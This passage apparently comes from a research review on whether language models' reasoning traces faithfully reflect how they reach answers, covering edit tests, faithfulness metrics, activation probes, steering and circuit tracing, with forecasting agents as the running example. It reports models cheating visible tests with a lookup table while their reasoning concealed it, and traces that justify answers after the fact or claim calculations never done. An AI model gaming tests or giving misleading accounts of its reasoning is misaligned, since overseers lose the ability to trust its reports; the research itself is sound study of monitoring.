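Kang and colleagues sorted by hand 60 responses in which the model could continue freely. It openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In 13.3%, it reasoned with the wrong number but then gave the correct answer without explanation. In the remaining 10%, it added a step that made the error harmless. After an edit produced "252 + 500", for example, it subtracted 325 and arrived at the correct total of 427. A test that checks only the final answer would group misleading explanations like this one with the open corrections.

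The researchers then looked for a change inside the model. They recorded its attention patterns during 20 ordinary additions. They imposed these patterns on the model while it processed edited traces, so that it could not shift its attention away from the altered number. The results are for the step that adds the tens:

| Attention during the edited run | Model follows the edited number |
|---|---|
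| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Copied from ordinary runs | 73.3% |

Copying attention from edited runs did not raise the rate, so the increase comes from using ordinary attention, not from the copying itself. The model probably uses the written number in ordinary runs but relies on other information when the number looks wrong. An edit test can therefore find little dependence on a step that the model normally depends on.

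This evidence comes from one simple task, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern. Imposing attention could also distort the result. Still, the finding matters for forecasting because an altered base rate will often contradict an article that the agent can still read. Researchers could limit this problem by changing the article and the trace together, or by editing a judgment that nothing else in the context contradicts.

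### Testing the metrics on known cases

To check whether these tests measure faithfulness, researchers need cases where they know how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by giving one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France and another copy the false fact that London is. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

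A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The researchers measured how often this happened, which they call diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs

One study tested seven metrics, including all four from Lanham and colleagues, on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that require several facts. Of the other three, one inserts words into the question, another checks whether the explanation helps a different model predict the answer, and the third compares the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. With Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all seven often did no better than a random baseline.

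Metrics that measured the size of a change did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. Ties may explain part of this gap, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and a yes-or-no metric produces many ties.

The known cases also have weaknesses. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the false facts in the prompt and assumed that the model relied on them. They then used explanations constructed to match those facts instead of the model's own. A metric could therefore fail because the explanation was unlike text the model would generate, which is the same problem that affects artificial edits.

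Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared metrics with human judgments of whether each trace was faithful. One metric is the average change in the probability of the original answer when each step is removed in turn. A larger change is supposed to indicate a more faithful trace, but in random pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the faithful one scored higher only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

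Even when the answer was correct, the average score was 0.230 for traces that people judged faithful and 0.405 for those they judged to be after-the-fact justifications. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can work out a missing step again, while one that is justifying a given answer can't. If so, step removal measures how strongly the answer depends on the text, which isn't the same as faithfulness.

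Human labels don't directly record how a model reached its answer, and the annotators probably knew which answers were correct. To avoid relying on labels, Angdembay and colleagues also collected problems that a model first got wrong, then got right after a hint that its trace never mentioned. Step removal again ranked the traces from these hinted problems as more faithful than traces from problems the model had solved without help. However, the model solved 59% of the hinted problems in one fresh attempt without the hint, so many of these answers may have changed by chance. The comparison also favours their explanation, because one group consists of problems the model could already solve.

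Angdembay and colleagues cite a similar result from Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), who found that metrics that alter the reasoning scored below chance against a constructed ground truth. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that faithfulness metrics measure different properties and should be evaluated together. A forecaster that scores well on step removal might therefore do badly on another test.

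### Measuring and training the flow of information

Jia and colleagues developed measurements that leave the words of the trace unchanged. One method stops the answer from drawing on either the prompt or the trace, then measures how far the probabilities of possible answers shift. Another calculates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in the internal representation of each token. If *gₜ* is this sensitivity for token *t*, the trace's share is

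Grad-Nec = sum of *gₜ* over the trace ÷ sum of *gₜ* over the prompt, trace and answer

The prompt's share, Grad-DE, uses the same denominator. A high Grad-Nec and a low Grad-DE suggest that the answer depends more on the written reasoning than on a direct route from the prompt. To measure sufficiency, the researchers give a separate model the trace without the prompt and calculate how uncertain it is about the answer.

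A check of the measurements used only science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. AI judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its reasoning traces for these questions, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the sensitivity and uncertainty measures. Blocking access to the trace gave the opposite ranking, because it changed Qwen's answers less.

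Comparing two models is a weak check, since a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. The sensitivity measure also favours long traces because it adds up the values for all tokens. If every token mattered equally and the answer's tokens were ignored, a 900-token trace after a 100-token prompt would have a share of 0.90, and a 300-token trace after the same prompt would have 0.75.

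Jia and colleagues also tried to make models rely more on their reasoning. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, changes reinforcement learning so that only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to weight updates. The other methods block the route from prompt to answer during an update, block only the training signal along that route, or disturb the model's representation of the prompt.

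In the first experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. All four methods increased mentions, but any trace containing the hinted number counted as a mention, even if the hint was correct and the model had calculated the number independently. In a more convincing test, the researchers changed the hint in either the prompt or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the hint in the prompt increasingly outweighed the one in the trace. CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods largely prevented this.

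In the second experiment, models had to fix faulty code and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by storing the expected test results in a lookup table. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never revealed the cheating. After training with CoT Gradient or two of the other methods, it did so much more often, but the models still cheated.

In the third experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics without hints, then tested with wrong hints added. Models trained with CoT Gradient were as accurate as those trained the ordinary way and followed the wrong hints about as often. But models explicitly acknowledged the hints less often as ordinary training went on, while the rate stayed stable with CoT Gradient. This suggests that developers can make a trace more informative without losing accuracy, at least on mathematics.

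Forecasting would be a harder case because a forecaster may read dozens of articles, and a trace that carried all their influence would have to record every detail that affected the probability. Making the model depend more on its trace could reduce accuracy if the trace omitted evidence that the model would otherwise use directly.

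## Measurements of what the model represents before and during its reasoning

Researchers who run a model on their own computers can record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They can check whether these numbers contain the forecast before the model writes it. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something about the model from its activations.

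### How to train a probe

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Eternis-Forecaster 8B's answer would be right. The forecaster answered each of roughly 50,000 training questions once, and an AI judge marked the answers. For each response, the researchers recorded the activations at one layer, from the start of the prompt up to a chosen point in the reasoning. They then trained the probes to predict the judge's marks from these activations, without changing the forecaster's weights.

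Responses vary in length, so a probe first has to pool the activations of all the tokens into a fixed-size vector. Mean pooling averages them, so a few decisive tokens can have little effect on the result when there are thousands of others.

Attention pooling takes a weighted average over the tokens. The probe learns a list of numbers *q* and gives each token a weight proportional to e^(*q*·*x*), where *x* is the list of that token's activations. This way, a token that carries a decisive fact can count for more than punctuation.

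Covariance pooling measures which patterns occur together on the same tokens. The probe learns two ways of reducing a token's activations to 64 numbers, multiplies every number in one set by every number in the other, and averages each of the 4,096 products over all tokens. If two patterns each have a value of 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, mean pooling gives 0.5 for both, whether or not they occur on the same tokens. Their average product is 0.5 if they occur on the same half and 0 if they occur on opposite halves.

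The last step is the same for all three. The probe computes a weighted sum *z* of the pooled numbers and converts it to a probability:

*p*(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The training penalty is −ln *p* if the answer was right and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was wrong. For a wrong answer, the penalty is 2.30 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.92 at *p* = 0.6.

The researchers compared probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers score 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated.

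### What the probes found in a forecaster

The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the forecaster had written any reasoning. For their main comparison, Sarfati and colleagues used a covariance probe at layer 21 that also read most or all of the reasoning. It scored 0.76 too. They write that the probes improve as the reasoning proceeds, but that is hard to reconcile with these two figures.

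The forecaster's stated confidence ranked its answers as well as the probe did, but the probe was better calibrated. The forecaster was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The researchers then repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

| | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence |
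|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The GLM probes' advantage in ranking may come partly from reading answers or probabilities that the model had already written in its reasoning. When the researchers excluded responses that contained them, GLM-4.5-Air's probe kept a clear lead of 0.110. GLM-4.7-Flash's lead was 0.055, which could be due to chance, and only 423 of its 2,960 test responses were usable.

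The calibration comparison gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on thousands of marked answers while the stated confidence was not corrected. Platt scaling or a similar method could use the same answers to correct the stated confidence without changing the ranking. Sarfati and colleagues included such a correction in a separate test on competition mathematics. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence accurately, the calibration error was 0.125 for the corrected confidence and 0.143 for the probe. A developer who only wants better-calibrated forecasts may therefore not need a probe.

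The probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on unfamiliar questions. Its calibration error was 0.064 on sports questions, against 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, against 0.178. These results matter because the researchers seem to have used the main test questions to pick the layer-21 probe from 756 candidates (36 layers, three kinds of pooling and seven reading points), which would make its score on those questions slightly too good.

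Eternis and Goodfire both had an interest in the results. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it benefits if probes look useful. The finding that the forecaster is overconfident does not benefit Eternis, which made it. However, outsiders can't repeat the article tests exactly, because those used a version of the question set that is not public.

### Predicting success without knowing the answer

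The probe's early AUROC of 0.76 measures how well it predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Sarfati and colleagues take this as support for their view that much of the forecast is fixed before the reasoning starts, but a probe could predict correctness from the difficulty of the question without any information about which answer the model will give.

Part of the probe's performance could come from detecting whether the news passages contain the answer. Suppose 10% of prompts contain it, and the forecaster gets 90% of those questions right and 30% of the others, roughly in line with its results. A probe that detected only this would have an AUROC of about 0.62. Recognising familiar topics or questions with few plausible answers could raise the AUROC further.

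The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the end-of-prompt probe uses only information about the question, so it must give every run on that question the same score, whether the run ends in a right or wrong answer. Comparing right and wrong runs on the same question would test whether a later probe captures more information. The published scores pool runs from all questions, so a later probe can also score well by recognising hard questions, which is easier than telling right runs from wrong ones on the same question.

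### When the forecast moves and the wording doesn't

Sarfati and colleagues also applied a probe to the forecaster in their tests with removed and fabricated articles. Across the 1,792 changes to the prompt, the sizes of the shifts in the probe's estimate and in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.565. The two shifted in the same direction 83.6% of the time.

In the 107 removals where the forecast moved but the wording of the reasoning changed no more than usual, the probe's estimate still moved by an average of 0.065. It moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning.

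That description claims too much, because the probe pools activations from the prompt as well as the reasoning. Removing an article therefore changes the probe's input even if the model then reasons exactly as before. The probe may also pick up probabilities written in the reasoning, and a change from "so about 0.6" to "so about 0.5" would barely affect the measure of wording. When the researchers compared rankings for the GLM models, they excluded reasoning that gave away the answer or the probability, but they describe no such check for the article tests.

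Comparing the probe's correlation of 0.565 with the 0.215 for changes in wording also overstates the probe's advantage. The 0.215 covers only the 1,303 removals, while the 0.565 also includes 489 insertions, most of which swayed the forecaster. Adding a group with large shifts can raise a correlation even if the relationship within each group is weak.

Even a perfect match would show only that the model's confidence had changed, not which article changed it. The method also needs a second run with a different prompt for comparison, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

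### Answers that are readable early

A probe that predicts the answer itself gives more direct evidence of when a model settles on it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes that use a model's activations up to any point in the response to predict which of four options it will finally choose. The team includes Sarfati, and most of its members work at Goodfire, so the two studies are not independent.

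The researchers compared the probes with two other methods at each point in the reasoning. One was early answering, which forces the model to answer partway through. In the other, they showed the text so far to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted the final choice or replied that the text gave no clear sign of one.

The results differed between the two question sets. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved as the model wrote. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast using the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose. A difference near zero means they rose at about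 the same rate.

| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU questions, so a poor fit to GPQA could explain some of the contrast. But forced answers, which need no training, show the same pattern. Within one family of models, the larger models' answers were also easier to decode at the start of their reasoning on MMLU, as one would expect if they could more often answer without reasoning.

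In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, and this hardly changed afterwards. Meanwhile, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, though it could also be described more mildly as checking an answer the model already favoured. The monitor was instructed not to treat discussion of the options as a preference, so any model that checks its options before naming one will show a gap between the probe and the monitor.

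OpenForesight's short factual questions are closer to MMLU, while questions that require combining a base rate with a deadline may be closer to GPQA. This is a guess, because Boppana and colleagues tested no forecasting questions, and a probability isn't chosen from four options as an MMLU or GPQA answer is.

### Can an early answer still change?

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes changed an answer that the probe had predicted with high confidence. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B reached 90% while the model was applying Python 2 rules. In the 38th paragraph of its reasoning, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

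Such changes are uncommon on easy questions, but they affect accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model used 68% fewer tokens but lost about 3% of its original accuracy.

The text also gives some indication of whether the model has settled on an answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's output stayed at or above 90% throughout. Those responses contained 0.020 changes of course per paragraph, such as "wait" followed by a correction, compared with 0.045 in the others. But the researchers found no consistent timing between these remarks and shifts in the probe's output, so a "wait" doesn't reliably mark when the model changes its answer internally.

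Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, give a stronger example of an early answer that later text can overturn. They asked five small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. A probe on the last token before the reasoning predicted each model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.988. But when they replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

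### Reading a decision or the next word

A model that is about to write "Paris" must have information about Paris in its activations, even if it then rules Paris out. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether answer probes detect this information rather than a decision. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and read its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong one.

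One probe was right 96.6% of the time about which name the model was about to write. Another probe of the same design, trained to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before it.

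This is compatible with the MMLU result in *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues also tried the same kind of attention probe on Qwen3-8B with MMLU questions, where it predicted the final answer much better than the next option mentioned. The probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's choice 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

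The two experiments used different questions, models and probe designs. An attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. Forecasting traces have much the same problem as the puzzles. A model that writes "a naive estimate would be 60%" and then rejects it must represent 60% just before writing the number, so a probe could detect 60% even though it isn't the model's forecast. Researchers who probe for a forecast should therefore also train a probe on the next number the model mentions.

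### Changing the activations instead of reading them

A pattern that a probe can read from the model's activations may have no effect on the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the pattern and checking whether the answer changes. One method is steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model generates text.

Cox and colleagues steered their five models towards the opposite answer by pushing the activations along the probe's direction. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to it. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers in every model and task. The random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, as would happen if a badly disrupted model were guessing between two options. In one case where steering flipped the answer, the model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player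 and drew the conclusion that followed.

This shows that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the answer was settled before the reasoning, because the researchers applied the push to every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the answer itself. Steering was also much less effective in a model trained to reason at length, where neither kind of push flipped many answers.

Han and colleagues copied Qwen3.5-4B's internal state from just before it named one candidate to just before it named another. The model then named the first candidate instead 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the copied state came from a random place in the same response. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no intervention, so there is little sign that the copied state influenced it. A separate attempt to steer the final answer changed none of 400 answers, but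 the researchers consider that experiment a failure because it produced no effect even where one should have been easy to get.

Sarfati and colleagues' probes predict correctness, and Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested whether steering a model towards what such probes detect improves its answers. They trained a tiny model, with 3 million parameters, to combine six numbers into a target such as 425, writing out each step and going back when it reached a dead end. Probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. Steering the model towards "correct" did not consistently improve its answers. In the most successful settings, it fixed 5 of 256 answers and broke 3 or 4 others.

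The failure isn't surprising, because a signal that an answer is wrong doesn't contain the right answer. Strengthening the opposite signal may change the model's confidence without helping its calculation. A model this small may not resemble a forecaster, and in a forecaster it would be more useful to test whether steering along a correctness probe's direction changes the stated probability.

None of these teams intervened on the activations of a forecasting model. The most informative experiment would change the forecaster's activations only while it reads the prompt, then let it reason normally. If pushing them towards "Westminster Magistrates' Court" changed the final answer, the early state would be a cause of that answer. If the model returned to its original answer during its reasoning, the probe would have found only a first guess.

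Researchers could run a similar test for the article removals. They could keep an article in the prompt but replace the activations on its tokens with those from a neutral article. By blocking the article's influence on the reasoning and on the final number separately, they could measure how much of the shift in the forecast bypassed the written reasoning, which a probe alone can't do.

### Detecting unfaithful traces from activations

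Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used activations to classify whole traces as faithful or unfaithful. Their method relies on the Jacobian lens, a way to describe activations at any layer in terms of words by estimating how a small change at that layer would affect the words the model is likely to write later.

The researchers divided each trace into five stages and compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same questions. For each layer and stage, they found the words most closely associated with the faithful traces, such as "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier used the strength of these associations, and how they changed across layers and stages, to label new traces.

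The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, was 0.749 over five datasets with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B. Chance is 0.5. The classifier did best on traces written after a misleading hint (0.852 with Qwen) and worst on difficult biomedical questions (0.641). An ordinary probe on the last token of the reasoning scored nearly as high on the hint traces (0.819).

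The title of Wang and colleagues' paper overstates what the experiment measured, because most of the traces came from other models. The researchers fed traces from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash through Qwen and Llama, then recorded Qwen's and Llama's activations. Those activations show how a second model represents the text, but they can't reveal how GPT-4o-mini reached its answer. The method is therefore closer to an unusual way of reading traces than to a measurement of the original computation.

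The labels on the hint traces support the same conclusion. A trace was labelled faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint, and a classifier can learn to recognise that acknowledgement from the text. A proper test of the idea would use activations recorded while the model was writing its own trace.

### One calculation traced step by step

Researchers use probes to look for a pattern they have chosen in advance, and circuit tracing to try to work out which internal steps produced an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped how the active features influenced one another.

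For 36 + 59, they found two main paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other computed the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

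Barez and colleagues pointed out that Claude, when explaining how it did the addition, described the method taught in school. The step of adding 6 and 9 loosely matches the last-digit path, but the tracing found no sign of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own internal way of doing the arithmetic.

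Lindsey and colleagues also changed the last-digit feature to check that it affected the model's answer. The same feature is active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 36 plus a number ending in 9. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. The probe studies of forecasting have no comparable check.

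Claude explained its answer to 36 + 59 only after giving it, but Anthropic also examined reasoning that Claude wrote before answering. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, its features represented the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

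These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of the computation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the substitute network captured only part of it. If the method doesn't detect a calculation, the model may still have performed it. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, while the prompts in the OpenForesight test set average about 2,900 tokens before the forecaster has written any reasoning.

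## What people and AI judges learn from reading reasoning traces

Most people who want to check a forecast can't edit the model's reasoning or record its activations, but they can read it. Reading the reasoning often reveals that an agent misread a rule or overlooked a fact. It is much harder to tell from the text whether the mistake changed the forecast.

### Experts reviewing an agent's worst forecasts

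*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, introduced Bench to the Future 2, a benchmark of 1,417 questions from October 2025. Each question has a stored set of web pages, so agents can search without finding later news. The researchers asked expert human forecasters to review 130 forecasts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The sample combined the roughly 5% of forecasts that scored worst with the roughly 5% that did worst relative to the reference system, a more accurate system the researchers had built.

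The experts judged most of the 130 forecasts to be of high quality but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Some were errors of technique, such as arguing against an extreme version of an outcome and then lowering the probability of a milder version too, or keeping to a base rate after the process behind it had changed. Others were errors about people, such as misjudging what political and business leaders stood to gain or whether they would do what they had said. The researchers counted only errors that the agent repeated in a second run.

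Liptay and colleagues included the comparison with the reference system to guard against hindsight, since that system had forecast better without knowing the outcome. This helps only partly, because the outcome still determines which forecast was better. If one system forecasts 72% and the other 30%, which one looks foolish depends on whether the event happens. As the researchers acknowledge, the sample also leaves out the agent's accurate forecasts, some of which may have rested on equally bad reasoning. A fairer test would give experts a mix of good and bad forecasts without telling them the outcomes.

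### The Nigerian strike

One of the 24 questions asked whether ASUU, the union of Nigerian university lecturers, would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A two-week warning strike had started on 13 October, too early to count. The agent gave 72% in one run and 75% in another, while the reference system gave 30%. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the answer was no.

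At turn 5 of 13, the agent misread the rules and wrote that the warning strike had already met the conditions. It corrected itself at turn 7. At turn 9 it noted that the union's president, Chris Piwuna, had said the union would meet again after the two weeks and that any next phase "will be total and there will be no going back." The final answer quoted the threat but left out the planned meeting. Liptay and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook a bargaining position for a commitment.

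That reading is plausible, though it makes the final answer sound more one-sided than it was. The agent mentioned progress on five of the union's seven demands and treated an indefinite strike as something the union's executive had yet to declare. The record has other weak points. At turn 12 the agent noted that many branches had voted to continue the current strike. In its final answer it changed this to "continue/escalate", though prolonging that strike would not have counted. The agent also claimed that recent warning strikes had mostly led to indefinite ones, but it never searched for how earlier strikes had ended.

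Reading the trace doesn't show how many percentage points the missing hedge changed the forecast by. The agent may still have had its note from turn 9 in its context and used it without repeating it. Someone could test this by rerunning the last turn many times, with and without a reminder of the hedge. A drop in the average forecast from 72% to 50% with the reminder would mean the omission mattered a great deal, while a drop to 71% would mean something else led to the 72% forecast.

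A second case came close to such a test by accident. The agent gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of the year. It had run 17 searches, mostly about bill numbers and procedure, and none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The summit gave the government a reason to pass the bill, and the house passed it 12 days before the summit opened. In its second run, the agent found information about COP30 but still gave only 35%.

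### What the more accurate system wrote

Liptay and colleagues also compared the systems' final rationales. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each rationale and ranked ten forecasting practices by how prominent they were in it. The practices come from CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist for training human forecasters. The table shows how often each of four practices ranked in the top three.

| Practice | Reference system | Opus 4.6 agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | GPT-5.4 agent |
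|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem or post-mortem | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Wildcards (unlikely events) | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

In a pre-mortem, a forecaster imagines that the forecast has turned out wrong and looks for the most likely reason. The researchers see awareness of uncertainty as the main difference between the reference system and the others.

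Some of the gap is an effect of ranking. Every rationale has exactly three top places, so when one practice takes fewer of them, others take more. Hunting for information fell 56 points from the Opus agent to the reference system, whose rationales had extra structure. The human experts considered the comparison unrealistic for that practice. A clear difference remains when it is left out, with pre-mortems taking 14% of the remaining top places in the reference system's rationales and 5% in the Opus agent's.

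This doesn't show that pre-mortems made the reference system more accurate. The researchers list several ways to improve accuracy, including averaging several runs, supplying forecasts on related questions and correcting biases found in the rationales. Averaging helps regardless of what the rationales contain, and a plain mean of four agents closed over a third of the gap in Brier score. Looking for biases would also tend to produce text about how the forecast could be wrong. Among the three ordinary agents, GPT-5.4's rationales included pre-mortems more often than Gemini's, but its forecasts were less accurate.

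An experiment could compare otherwise identical agents with and without a pre-mortem. The results would still be hard to interpret because, as Liptay and colleagues point out, telling an agent to attend to something doesn't ensure that it does.

### Hedging that appears in the text

Alur and colleagues illustrate hedging with two traces from OpenAI's o3. In the first, the model forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It estimated the base rate at about 61%, started from a forecast of 62%, listed some risks and lowered the forecast to 60%. In the second, it forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model used this to calculate a 0.13% chance that he would lose it in any given week. It then listed the Paris pool opening for training and the risk of a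 Wikipedia update, and cut its forecast from 98% to 97% as a hedge.

Both events happened, but the hedges weren't necessarily mistakes. Swimmers are more likely to break records at a major meet, which is a good reason to forecast below the base rate.

In these traces, the model openly cut its estimates by only one or two percentage points, far less than the general pull towards 50% that Platt scaling has to correct. If the traces are typical, most of the excess caution is already in the starting estimate, before the model mentions hedging. A reader would notice the habit but badly underestimate its size, which can be measured much better by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

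### Do better explanations come with better forecasts?

The largest study of this question, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used 55,463 rationales that people wrote during a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 features, such as statistical reasoning, confirmation bias and reliance on gut feeling. A regression then combined the features into a single quality score.

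The score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, measured against other recent forecasts on the same question, so it accounted for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation with forecasters' accuracy over a whole season was higher, at 0.51, because luck averages out over many questions.

The quality score was better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score. The average Brier score relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

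Other forecasters in the same tournament rated 5,190 of the rationales on how well they applied CHAMPS KNOW, the checklist from the Bench to the Future 2 comparison. Their ratings were less correlated with forecast accuracy than the AI-based score was on the same rationales (0.07 compared with 0.23). The raters seem to have rewarded length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, but that measure of length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

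However, GPT-4o saw the probability that went with each rationale, while the human raters did not. In the model for individual forecasts, the feature with the most weight was whether the rationale matched the forecast, which can't be judged without the probability. The AI-based score therefore partly reflected the forecast itself. In a later dataset of 42,809 rationales, human ratings did slightly better than the AI-based score on individual forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse on forecasters' average accuracy (0.33 against 0.46).

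These results may not apply to AI agents. Half of the tournament rationales had 35 words or fewer, and weak forecasters often revealed themselves by appealing to instinct or citing a single cause. A language model can write several fluent paragraphs with base rates and counterarguments for a poor forecast as easily as for a good one. The study is also correlational, and Karvetski and colleagues note that people's rationales can omit their real reasoning or justify a forecast after the fact.

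### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

When experts blame a forecast on one sentence, they assume they can tell which sentences the model relied on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 people on this with reasoning about simple mathematics problems. Each of the 50 questions showed a target sentence and four earlier ones. Deleting one of the four made the model write something different in place of the target, while deleting any of the other three did not. Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

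In one example, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to plan its approach instead. An earlier sentence that gives the distance seems the more obvious influence, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the model could reread the distance in the problem.

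The test therefore covers only what the model would write next, not what determined its answer. A model that skips a fact in one sentence may state it in the next. The result is a good reason to distrust readers' intuitions about single sentences, but people may still be able to tell which evidence led to a conclusion.

Du and colleagues tested how each step in a mathematics solution affected the final answer. They had a model finish the solution 50 times from each step, without deleting any steps, and counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points with at least 95% confidence. For the small model in the main test, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, only 1.8% of steps qualified.

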